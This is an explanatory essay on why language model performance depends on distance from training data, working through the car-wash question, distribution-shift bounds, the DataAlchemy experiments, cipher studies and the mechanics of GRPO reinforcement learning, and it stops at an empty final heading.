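# How a language model's performance depends on its distance from the training data, and why hidden reinforcement-learning data make it hard to predict

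## What does it mean for a request to be near or far from a model's training data?

A large language model is a computer program that continues a piece of text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers build one by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it does well on a huge stock of training material. The same model can do a specialist's work on one request and get another wrong that most people would find easier. Such uneven performance is usually called "jagged", a word that caught on after a 2023 Harvard Business School working paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues described a "jagged technological frontier" between the tasks that AI handled well and the ones it didn't. A common explanation is that models do well on requests that resemble their training material and badly on requests that don't.

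Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a version of this explanation in April 2026 at an event run by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. His example was a model that can reorganise a codebase of 100,000 lines, yet advises a person who wants to wash their car to walk to a car wash 50 metres away. In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, Karpathy (2026) says that users will "fly" if their task lies inside what reinforcement learning covered and struggle if it lies outside the training data. The model comes with "no manual", so users have to find out which tasks are which by trying them. In a post on X shortly after the talk, Karpathy (2026) compared the first situation to running on rails and the second to cutting through jungle with a machete. He also wrote that he was "not 100% satisfied" with the account.

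### Do models still fail the car-wash question?

The car wash question predates the talk. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, trace it to a social media post of February 2026, in which all four chat assistants recommended walking. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, then asked 53 models the question ten times each, through a gateway run by his company, Opper. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered correctly every time, and 33 never did. Opper also had 10,000 people answer the same question by pressing one of two buttons. Only 71.5% of them chose "drive", so the question is a little less trivial than it may seem.

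In the transcript of the talk, Sequoia Capital's *Andrej Karpathy* (2026), Karpathy named Claude Opus 4.7 and claimed that today's best models "will" recommend walking. In the edited version that he posted himself, "will" became "may" and the model's name was removed. The softer wording looks right. In May 2026 the blogger chorrocks, in *The Carwash Test, Part II*, got a correct answer from Opus 4.7 with adaptive thinking on ("thinking" means writing out intermediate steps before answering). GPT-5.5 failed with thinking off and passed with it on. This is thin evidence, because each setting was run only once, with slightly different wording of the question. None of these tests includes Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, which came out later.

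The famous example is ageing, but strong models still failed questions of the same type in the summer of 2026. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that hide an impossible premise under numbers and practical detail, such as carrying water with a slotted spoon or paying with a photograph of banknotes. The best of 12 models, Opus 4.7, spotted the problem and declined to go along with it in 54.8% of cases, compared with 45.5% for GPT-5.5. These results don't show how often models fail in everyday use because, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, they selected requests that a strong model had already failed.

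### Where the training data come in

Karpathy's explanation depends on how developers train a model, which they do in stages.

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer collects a very large body of text and adjusts the model to better predict each next token. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any kind of document but doesn't reliably behave like an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model then learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

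In that last stage, the model practices in an RL environment, which contains a task or a family of tasks, a starting state, the tools the model may use, and a grader that scores each attempt. For bug fixing, the starting state could be a copy of some software with a fault in it. The tools could be a text editor and a command line, and the grader could run unit tests, which are small automatic checks of whether the code behaves as it should. After each attempt, the developer restores the original copy and the model tries again. When the grader is an automatic check like this one, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

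Not every task fits into such a setup. In November 2025 Karpathy gave three conditions for a task that a model can practise. The environment has to be resettable, so that a new attempt can start from scratch, efficient, so that the model can make many attempts, and rewardable, meaning that an automated process can score each attempt. Bug fixing meets all three conditions, but advising somebody on whether to leave their job meets none of them very well, because nobody can rerun the person's life, each attempt takes years, and no program can score how it turned out.

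In the 2026 talk, Karpathy added a second factor, whether the laboratories care about a task. They build environments for work that brings in money, especially code. Many tasks that a program could easily check never enter training because nobody would pay much for the skill. The written summary of the talk expresses this as a formula: a spike in capability is roughly verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value. The formula gives no way to measure its four terms, so it is better read as a slogan than used for calculation. An AI model drafted the summary from the talk and Karpathy's earlier posts, and he read it through before publishing it.

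Andrej Karpathy's microGPT fits the training and running of a small language model into a single Python file. He repeatedly asked models to simplify the code further, and they couldn't, even though code is among the subjects models are trained on most heavily. He guesses that RL rewards code that works but gives little or no reward for code that is short and clean. If he's right, a request can be within a model's strongest field and still be far from anything it was trained to do.

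### The chess example

Karpathy also gives the example of chess, which GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5. He says the skill improved more than it otherwise would have because somebody at OpenAI had decided to add a large amount of chess data to the pretraining set. Many people had attributed the improvement to general progress.

The claim that OpenAI added chess games to GPT-4's training data rests on Karpathy's word. In the talk he called it public information that he had seen on the internet, but he didn't name the document. Even if OpenAI did add the games, we still wouldn't know how much of the improvement in chess they caused, because GPT-4 was also a better model than GPT-3.5 overall. To find out, one would have to train GPT-4 with and without the games and compare the two versions. Karpathy offers no such comparison, and the summary says only that the extra data "may" have been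 part of the reason.

The chess games went into pretraining, while his remark about flying and struggling is mostly about RL. A request can be close to the pretraining data and far from the RL data, or the reverse. Chess may be a fair example of data producing a skill, but it isn't evidence about what RL covers.

### Four kinds of distance

A training distribution is the range of texts or tasks that a developer trained a model on, together with how often each kind occurred. Each training stage has its own. The deployment distribution is the range of requests that users send, together with how often each kind occurs. If p(x) is the share of training examples of kind x, and q(x) is the share of user requests of that kind, distribution shift occurs whenever p and q differ. The shift can be large even when the training data included the kind of request that users send. For example, a bank might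 use a model only to fix bugs in an old programming language that made up 1% of the bug-fixing tasks in its training.

People call a request in-distribution if it is like the training examples and out-of-distribution if it isn't. This similarity is a matter of degree, and it depends on which features one compares. It helps to distinguish at least four kinds of distance.

Subject matter is the most obvious way a request can be near or far from a model's training data. If a model was trained on many chess games, a request about chess is near its training data, and a request about a board game invented last week is far from it, even if the new game is simpler.

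A task's structure can change while its subject stays the same. Li and colleagues compare going to the car wash to wash the car with going there to buy a gift card. The place, the distance and the choice between walking and driving are the same, but walking is right only for the gift card, because washing the car requires having it there. They built 100 such pairs, in which a small edit removes the hidden requirement and changes the answer, and tested ten models on them. Claude Opus 4.6 made the right choice essentially every time when the requirement applied. When it didn't apply, the model still acted as if it did in 18% of trials, compared with about 10% for human raters. GPT-5.4 did so in 31%. A test that included only the cases where the requirement applied would have missed these errors.

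The length of a prompt can matter too. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, a 2026 follow-up study, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the car-wash question with instructions to work through the situation, the task, the action and the result. The model answered correctly in all 100 trials. When the same instructions were placed inside a much longer production prompt, the standing text that a company puts before every user's message, the model was right in 0 of 20 trials with one version and 6 of 20 with another. Length probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since a production prompt also contains other instructions that may affect the answer.

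A request can also differ from the training data in its format, including the tools the model uses. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) tested general-purpose models on driving a real Toyota Corolla around a course of cones in a parking lot, using camera images and three software tools. The format of the tools' output and the framing of the task together determined whether the models drove or refused, although neither makes the steering harder.

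### Is the car wash near or far?

These distinctions make it hard to say whether the car-wash question is near or far from a model's training data. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, Chris Hay, a scientist at the company, gives the simple explanation that a model can make this kind of mistake if it hasn't seen this kind of question before. He adds that the failures come mostly from small models or ones with thinking switched off.

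But the experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that part of the trouble is familiarity. They took seven models whose weights are public and varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. At each distance d they computed a score s(d), the log-probability of "walk" minus that of "drive", so that a positive score favours walking. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is close. If the need to bring the car settled the matter, the car-wash score would stay below zero at every distance and its curve would be flat. In all seven models it sloped much like the coffee-shop curve instead, only lower:

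s_wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ, with δ negative and roughly constant.

The models give some weight to the need for the car, then, but also to the short distance. The six that got the original question wrong switched to "drive" only at a distance somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh answered correctly mainly because it had only a weak preference for walking, even for coffee ten metres away. A plausible reading is that the car-wash question is very near ordinary walk-or-drive questions in appearance but far from them in structure, and that the models respond to the appearance. They would then be answering by distance, which does decide the ordinary questions.

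Missing knowledge doesn't seem to be the problem either. Wu and colleagues took cases where a model had detected the trap and complied anyway, and asked about the same facts without the surrounding task. The models could often supply the relevant common sense. Prompting can also help. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the car-wash question from 0% to 85%, over 20 trials per condition, by adding the situation-task-action-result instructions. Such gains need checking, however. Li and colleagues found a prompt that raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9 points on one set of questions with hidden requirements but didn't improve the model's ability to tell their matched pairs apart. The prompt may just have made the model more cautious.

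It is unclear whether any of this counts against the distance account. A defender could reply that the extra instructions move the request closer to the training data. That may be true, but the defender could say the same whatever the result was.

### Two claims that need separate evidence

Karpathy claims that performance falls as requests get further from the training data, and that people outside the laboratories can't measure how far away a given request is. Either claim could be true without the other. If the data were public, performance could still fall with distance, but users could at least in principle look up where their task lies. If performance doesn't depend much on distance, secrecy about the data matters much less for predicting failures.

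Researchers can test whether performance depends on distance from the training data by training models on data they control. This is harder to check on commercial models, because developers don't disclose their reinforcement-learning data. Without knowing what a model was trained on, one can attribute any failure to the request being far from the training data, and any success to something similar being in it. For example, when Anthropic's models passed the car-wash test in adaptive mode, chorrocks couldn't tell whether they handled the problem better or whether the viral question had entered their training data. He also couldn't explain why DeepSeek's R1 failed in April and passed in May after an update.

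Even a developer's own account of its training data can be wrong. Anthropic (2025) first reported in a system card, the document that laboratories publish about a new model, that it had trained only on the public training set of the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-1. It later corrected this to say that the training data came from a reshuffled mix of the public training and test sets. The correction did not affect the published scores, which came from a separate, semi-private set that Anthropic had not trained on. But anyone who had used the first version to work out how far a puzzle was from the training data would have used the wrong list of training puzzles.

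## Why would performance fall with distance from the training data?

A developer trains a model by correcting the mistakes it makes on the training data. Training doesn't directly correct other mistakes the model would make on requests that the data don't contain, which is a reason to expect worse performance further from the data. This doesn't tell us how much worse, but a short mathematical argument gives an upper limit on the drop if we can measure the distance.

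### The basic bound

As before, let p(x) be the share of training examples of kind x, and q(x) the share of user requests of that kind. The total variation distance between the two is

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|,

where the sum runs over all kinds x. It is 0 if the training examples and the requests have the same mix, and 1 if they have no kind in common. A distance of 0.1 means that one would have to swap a tenth of the training mix for other material to match what users send.

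Now let ℓ(x) be the model's average loss on kind x, a penalty for mistakes that lies between 0 and some maximum B. Over the training distribution the loss averages Σ p(x)ℓ(x), and over users' requests it averages Σ q(x)ℓ(x). The difference is

Σ (q(x) − p(x)) ℓ(x).

Only kinds that are more common among the requests than in training can push this sum up. Their extra shares add up to exactly TV(p, q), and the loss on each is at most B. So

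loss on requests ≤ loss on the training distribution + B × TV(p, q).

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, then B = 1 and the average loss is the error rate. A model that errs on 2% of requests from the training distribution errs on at most 2% + 10% = 12% of requests from a distribution at a distance of 0.1.

A simple example reaches the limit. Suppose that 2% of the bug-fixing tasks in training are in COBOL, an old programming language, and the rest are in Python. The model fixes every Python bug and no COBOL bug, so its error is 2%. If a bank then uses it on a mix with 12% COBOL, the error rises to 12%. But a customer who used only Python would see no errors, and if the model were equally good at both languages, the mix would make no difference. The bound describes the worst case and doesn't imply that performance will fall.

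The bound also depends on what counts as a "kind". If every exact wording is its own kind, two sets of prompts that share no wording are at distance 1, even if the model treats them alike. The bound on the error is then 102%, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 100% anyway. The same problem arises for a single prompt, because its distance from the training distribution is 1 − p(x), which is almost exactly 1 for any prompt long enough to be new. For the bound to be useful, one has to measure distance in features that the model uses and apply the bound to a range of requests instead of a single one.

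### Measuring distance in features the model uses

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) works out a version of this for yes-or-no classifiers, using the example of a spam filter trained on one group's email and used by someone else. The paper criticizes total variation because nobody can estimate it accurately from a finite sample without further assumptions, and because it counts differences that could never affect the classifiers in question.

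Their alternative measures only the differences that such classifiers can detect. To estimate it, one takes unlabelled examples from both distributions and trains a classifier of the same type to tell which distribution each example came from. If the best such classifier has an error rate of e, averaged over the two groups, the estimated divergence is 2(1 − 2e). This is 0 when the classifier can only guess (e = 0.5) and reaches its maximum of 2 when the classifier is always right (e = 0).

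For their main result they apply the same idea to pairs of classifiers. Let d be twice the largest gap, between the two distributions, in how often any two classifiers of the chosen type disagree. Leaving out a term for sampling error, the bound is

error on requests ≤ error on the training distribution + ½d + λ.

The extra term λ is the lowest combined error that any one classifier of that type can reach on the two distributions. If λ is large, no such classifier does well on both, and training on one distribution can't produce a good model for the other.

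The car-wash question shows why the bound needs λ. Suppose a model's only input is the distance to a place. All its training examples are trips to a coffee shop 50 metres away, where walking is right, and all the requests are trips to a car wash 50 metres away, where driving is right. The inputs are identical, so d = 0. The model's training error is also 0, but it gets every request wrong. Any rule that is right for the coffee shop is wrong for the car wash, so λ = 1 and the bound still holds.

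Features that are too fine make every request look far from the data, and features that are too coarse make requests look near even when they need a different answer. The group had already called a good feature representation crucial in an earlier paper, *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*. One can't calculate λ without knowing the right answers to the requests. Ben-David and colleagues treat a small λ as the relevant case, which is reasonable for spam filtering but harder to defend for everything that people ask a chatbot. The bound is also for yes-or-no classifiers, while a language model writes whole answers, so the bound is a guide to what matters but doesn't give a number for any real model.

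### DataAlchemy: an experiment where the distance is known

The mathematics allows performance to fall with distance from the training data but does not require it, so we have to look at what models do. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) studied chain of thought, the steps in a model's written-out "thinking". They built an artificial world, DataAlchemy, in which they controlled everything the models saw.

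The "texts" in DataAlchemy are short strings of letters, and the tasks are operations on them. F1 moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPL becomes NCCY. F2 moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA. A typical problem gives a string and two operations to apply in order. For APPL with F1 and then F2, the model should write the intermediate step NCCY and then the answer, CCYN. Zhao and colleagues trained models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters (weights) from scratch on such problems, and also fine-tuned two existing models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Their strictest measure is exact match, which requires every letter of the steps and the answer to be right.

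| What the test problems contained | Trained from scratch | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations of operations seen in training | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A new combination of operations seen in training | 0.01% | 8.52% | 0.01% |
| A seen operation together with an unseen one | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only unseen operations | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The models in the second row had practised F1 twice, F1 then F2, and F2 then F1. When asked to apply F2 twice, they wrote the intermediate step correctly every time but got the answer wrong almost every time. The errors followed the nearest pattern from training. In one example, a model trained only on F1 then F2 had to apply F1 twice to HUSP. It correctly wrote UHFC, but then applied F2, as it had in training, and answered HFCU.

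Even the 0.01% seems to be luck. Zhao and colleagues point out that the two operations give the same result for a string like ANAN, so a model can apply the wrong one and still be right. This is true of only 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings. That is 0.006%, which would match the 0.01% after rounding if the test strings all had four letters, as in the paper's examples.

The opposite mismatch also occurred. Models trained on F1 then F2 and tested on F2 then F1 gave the right answer 100% of the time, but with the wrong intermediate step every time. The order of these two operations doesn't affect the result, so applying them in the trained order still gave the right answer. When Zhao and colleagues added a third operation, reversing the string, for which order does matter, this kind of success disappeared. Models now got some new combinations right in 7% to 9% of cases, still far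 below the 100% on familiar ones.

#### Length and format

Models trained only on four-letter strings scored 0% on strings of two, three, five and six letters. They tended to give answers of the length they were trained on. For example, one model answered the five-letter string IGLLQ with the four letters TYYV. This weakness depended partly on how the researchers packed the training texts. When they joined texts together and cut them into segments, the model was trained on a range of lengths and did better on new ones.

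The number of operations mattered in the same way. After fine-tuning on problems with two operations, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B solved all new problems with two operations, none with one, and almost none with three (0.26% for Qwen, 0% for LLaMA).

To test the effect of format, Zhao and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced tokens in the problems at random. With 5% noise, exact-match accuracy fell from 100% to 32% for LLaMA and to 10% for Qwen, and at 30% noise both were near zero. It's questionable how much of this drop is due to format, because deleting an operation or overwriting a letter changes the problem itself, and a person might not know what answer to give either.

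#### How little new data it took

In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model on some operations, then fine-tuned it on data that included a small share of examples of the missing operations. About 15 examples in 100,000 were generally enough for the model to generalise quickly to them. When the test strings were new arrangements of familiar letters, fine-tuning worked well only if the new examples were close to the test strings.

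Zhao and colleagues call fine-tuning "a patch, not a panacea", because it only widens the range of things the model has practised. That is fair, but the result is also hard to explain with a simple account based on distance. If the test consists only of the missing operations, making them a 0.00015 share of the training data lowers the total variation distance from 1 to 0.99985. The basic bound is useless at either value, yet the model goes from failing to succeeding. At least here, whether the data contain a kind of task at all matters much more than how large its share is. An outsider who knew the approximate mix of a model's training data could easily miss 15 examples in 100,000.

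### Does their theorem hold?

Zhao and colleagues also present a theorem as the foundation of their account. With probability at least 1 − δ,

test loss ≤ average loss on the n training examples + 2B × TV + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

The factor of 2 in the middle term is unnecessary, as the derivation above shows, but harmless. The error is in the last term. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of n independent draws is likely to stray from the true mean. This works for a model chosen before seeing the draws, so Ben-David and colleagues state their version for a fixed classifier. But in the proof by Zhao and colleagues, the n draws are the examples the developer fitted the model to.

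Suppose a model memorises a million training examples, answers those perfectly and gets everything else wrong. With δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.0012, so if the test problems come from the same distribution as the training problems, the theorem would limit the error to about 0.12%. But the error would be close to 100% as long as the test problems rarely repeat a memorised one. The theorem is false as stated because it doesn't account for the model having been fitted to the training examples. One could repair it by measuring the loss on examples that the developer kept out of training, or by adding a term for how flexible the model is.

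Another theorem in the appendix describes a threshold of novelty beyond which the chance of success falls exponentially, but its formula shows that there is no such threshold. The exponential fall follows from assuming that each new ingredient multiplies the chance of success by a fixed factor below 1. The formula for the threshold is ln(π₀)/κ, where π₀ is the chance of success on familiar problems and κ is positive. Since π₀ is at most 1, the formula never gives a value above 0.

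The experimental results don't rely on either theorem, so none of this affects them. But they are the only support for the claim that distance "governs" performance.

### Do toy models tell us anything about large ones?

The obvious objection is that DataAlchemy is too limited a setting. Training a model on only three combinations of two operations does little to teach it that the labels can be combined freely. In ordinary text, people combine words and methods in millions of ways, and a model trained on it might learn to make new combinations in general. Even small models sometimes handle new combinations. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) found that small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) generalised to them when the training data included chains of thought, though only within the same task.

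Zhao and colleagues concede that their setting may miss much of the richness of natural language. They reply that the pattern looked the same at every model size they tried, and that LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B behaved much like the models trained from scratch.

This reply is weaker than it sounds, because the two models were fine-tuned on about 3 million examples of one narrow exercise (24,000 steps of 128 examples, by the reported settings). A model that fails a one-step problem after 3 million two-step ones may well have had its broader habits overwritten. The result is good evidence that narrow training produces narrow behaviour, even in a model trained on a large part of the internet, but it is much weaker evidence about a model whose training was broad throughout.

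Some evidence suggests that large models make nearest-pattern errors even when nobody has narrowed them in this way. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes an analysis of 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 at ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games that come without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, found that the models kept mistaking new games for old ones such as Tetris, Frogger or Pong. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout and wasted its moves as a result. Both models scored below 1%. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 62.7% in the benchmark's standard setup, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), so large models can evidently get much better at unfamiliar games.

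### A puzzle solver that can't solve the easiest puzzle

*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) gives a more visible example. Bhatia trained a small GPT-style model from scratch on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. He generated a million random boards, solved each one with a conventional algorithm, and wrote each solution as a "sentence" made up of the starting board followed by the moves. The model learned to predict the next token of these sentences.

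On 3,000 new random boards, the model reproduced the algorithm's exact moves 2,996 times. It solved two of the remaining four by a different route and failed the other two. Memorising can't explain this, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards and the model had seen a million of them.

Bhatia then gave the model a board that was one move from solved. It made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed when the board was already solved and it only had to stop. It assigned a probability of more than 97% to its first wrong moves.

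This is because random boards are nearly always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a training set of a million would contain about 0.3 such boards on average. Nearly finished boards, which are the easiest for a person, were therefore about as far from this model's training data as legal boards can be.

Every one of the million solutions passes through a board that is one move from finished. The model had therefore been trained on the last move a million times, but always after a long series of other moves. It had never, or almost never, been given such a board written out at the start.

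Bhatia's model learned only this puzzle, so the objection to toy models applies to it too. But because he knew exactly what it was trained on, he could predict where it would fail.

### Common and rare tasks in pretraining

With real pretraining data, researchers have mostly had to estimate how common a task is. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) made the best-known attempt in *Embers of Autoregression*. They reasoned that a system trained to predict internet text should do better on common tasks and likely sentences, even for problems where likelihood ought not to matter.

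Decoding a simple cipher is such a problem. A model that predicts text is in effect looking for the output with the highest P(output | input), which by Bayes' rule is proportional to

P(input | output) × P(output).

A cipher has only one correct decoding, so the second factor, how likely the sentence is in general, shouldn't matter. But if the model has learned the cipher imperfectly, several decodings seem possible, and it tends to produce the likelier sentence. GPT-4 could decode "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from rot-13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places and that people use online to hide spoilers. With a shift of 12, which is over 100 times rarer in internet text, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

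To vary how likely a sentence was, McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some words with improbable ones, and then shuffled the result. They also compared common tasks with rare variants of about the same complexity. These are some of the scores for GPT-4:

| Task | What differed | Likely or common | Unlikely or rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | Probability of the answer | 51% | 13% |
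| Reversing a list of words | Probability of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | How common the variant is | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding in rot-13 | Probability of the input | 21% | 11% |

The same thing happened in arithmetic. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the answer wrong when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

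McCoy and colleagues claim only that some cases are harder for these models than others, not that the models can't do them. They used plain prompts without step-by-step instructions. They had no access to OpenAI's training data and used internet text as a stand-in, so "rare" here means rare on the internet.

#### Did reasoning models fix this?

A year later, the same group (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* reports that the gap between common and rare variants had mostly disappeared. On acronyms, for instance, o1-preview scored 100% when it had to use the first letter of each word and 99.9% when it had to use the second.

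That was partly because the tests had become too easy. When the researchers asked o1 to sort words that all began with "i", it did substantially better at alphabetical than at reverse alphabetical order. It also did better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12 when the hidden sentences were less likely. Even where the scores were equal, as with the acronyms, it sometimes used far more tokens on the rare variant.

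How likely the answer was still mattered a lot. On the cipher, o1's accuracy rose from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. o1 differs from GPT-4 in ways that OpenAI hasn't published, so we can't tell from comparing them whether reinforcement learning removes one effect and leaves the other.

This evidence is now old for the field. *Strategy-Induct* (2026), a paper on generating better prompts, comes closest to a recent replication with its breakdown of cipher results. It cites a 2024 finding that GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B did well with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common online, and worse with others. Its own prompting method helped most with the uncommon shifts, which suggests that the models' ordinary scores understated how well they could handle those shifts. But the models it tested include GPT-4o, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, all well behind today's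 best. How strong the effect is in a model like Claude Opus 5.5 is an open question.

#### Studies where the pretraining data are public

Researchers can avoid guessing at frequencies if they use models with known data. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compares models of the same size (3.36 billion parameters), each trained on 60 billion tokens from a different public collection of web text. For each collection, it measures how well the word frequencies match those of a benchmark. The measure is cross-entropy in bits, and a lower value means a closer match. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions with no relation to ARC-AGI, the results were:

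| Training collection | Cross-entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 11.19 | 73.65% |
| DCLM | 11.55 | 70.20% |
| C4 | 11.65 | 60.77% |

Nearly every word in the benchmark occurred in all three collections, so the difference lies in how often the words occurred. The order of the scores fits the distance account, but the sizes of the drops fit less well. The score drops by only 3 points from FineWeb-Edu to DCLM, where the change in cross-entropy is large, and by 9 points from DCLM to C4, where the change is small. The collections also differ in quality. FineWeb-Edu contains pages chosen for their educational value, which would help with school science regardless of word counts.

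Frequency can also mislead a model directly. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) tested OLMo-2 1B, a small model with public training data, on comparisons such as which of two countries is larger or which of two universities is older. The tests were run every 200 steps during the first 1,000 steps of pretraining. On at least seven of the nine kinds of comparison, how often the names occur was the strongest influence on the answers at every check. Relying on frequency can give the right answer, since people write more about large countries than small ones, but it will fail for a large country that few people write about. These checks cover only the beginning of training, and a finished model may have learned to use the actual areas and dates.

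### Models also learn methods

Models must learn more than answers, or they would fail whenever the numbers in a problem changed. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and Bae, 2024) investigated what else they learn. It estimated which documents in a sample of 2.5 billion pretraining tokens most influenced particular outputs of two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The outputs were answers to factual questions and to simple mathematical problems of three types.

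When answering factual questions, the models relied on mostly different documents for each question. In mathematics, a document that influenced how the models handled one problem often had a similar influence on other problems of the same type. Many of the most influential documents showed how to reach a solution, with a formula or a piece of code. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a method from many documents that used similar reasoning, rather than looking up answers.

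A question's distance from the training data should be judged by whether the data contain the method or fact needed to answer it. A problem with new numbers can be close if the data show the method often enough, while a factual question on a common subject may be far away if the one document with the answer is missing. The evidence covers simple mathematics and a sample of the data, so it doesn't show how well this holds for harder reasoning. This view of distance also fits the cipher results, in which GPT-4 seems to have learned a method for a shift of 13 without fully extending it to a shift of 12.

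Training data can be useful even when they have no subject matter. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) found that training models on abstract, rule-generated data before any ordinary text improved their later pretraining on language, code and mathematics. Such data are about as far from ordinary text in subject and vocabulary as training data can be, so a word-based measure of distance would have rated them as irrelevant.

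## What does reinforcement learning change in a model?

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model learns from its own attempts, so what it can learn depends on what it can already do. A few lines of arithmetic show this for Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common RL algorithm. The company DeepSeek introduced GRPO with its DeepSeekMath model and, as *OR Else* (2026) recounts, later used it at larger scale to train the reasoning model R1.

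### One step of GRPO

For each problem, GRPO does the following:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, for example eight.
2. A grader gives each attempt a reward r, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The algorithm computes an "advantage" for each attempt, A = (r − mean) / standard deviation, where the mean and standard deviation are those of the eight rewards.
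4. It adjusts the weights to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. The larger the advantage, the stronger the push.

Suppose two of the eight attempts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. (Some software divides by 7 instead of 8 when computing the standard deviation, which gives +1.62 and −0.54.) The rarer a success is within its group, the larger its advantage. A single correct attempt out of eight gets +2.65, while each of seven correct attempts gets only +0.38.

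GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, so it reinforces even a bad step if the final answer is right. The DataAlchemy models that reached correct answers through wrong intermediate steps would have earned the full reward.

### Why RL needs some successes to start from

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the problem teaches the model nothing. The same happens if all eight succeed. For a problem that the model solves with probability p, the chance that a group of N attempts contains both successes and failures is, as Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, set out,

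1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N.

For groups of eight, this gives:

| Chance of solving the problem in one attempt | Groups that give any signal |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 99% | 7.7% |

If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight attempts will include a success. Groups of 256 attempts would raise this to 92% but take 32 times as much computing.

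So RL improves what the model can already sometimes do, on the tasks that the developer gives it. It can also lead to new abilities. The model uses the same weights for every problem, so practice on one problem can raise its chance of solving another that it has never solved, and RL can then improve the model on that problem too. Researchers have long disagreed about how often this happens.

### Does RL add abilities?

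Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL using pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. They tested openly available models of up to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models they were trained from overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its RL-trained version at k = 128.

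Suppose a base model solves each of 100 benchmark problems 2% of the time, so its pass@1 is 2%. For a problem with success rate p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so at k = 256 the model reaches 99.4%. Now suppose RL makes the model always solve 60 of the problems and never solve the other 40. Its score is then 60% at every k. The RL model is far better on a single attempt, but it can no longer solve 40 problems that the base model could solve given enough attempts.

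Yue and colleagues saw a milder version of this during training. Over one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the RL-trained model could. They concluded that current RL makes a model find solutions more reliably but doesn't give it new ways of reasoning. By contrast, the distilled model they tested, which was trained to imitate the written-out reasoning of a stronger model, had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k.

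### What pass@k can and can't show

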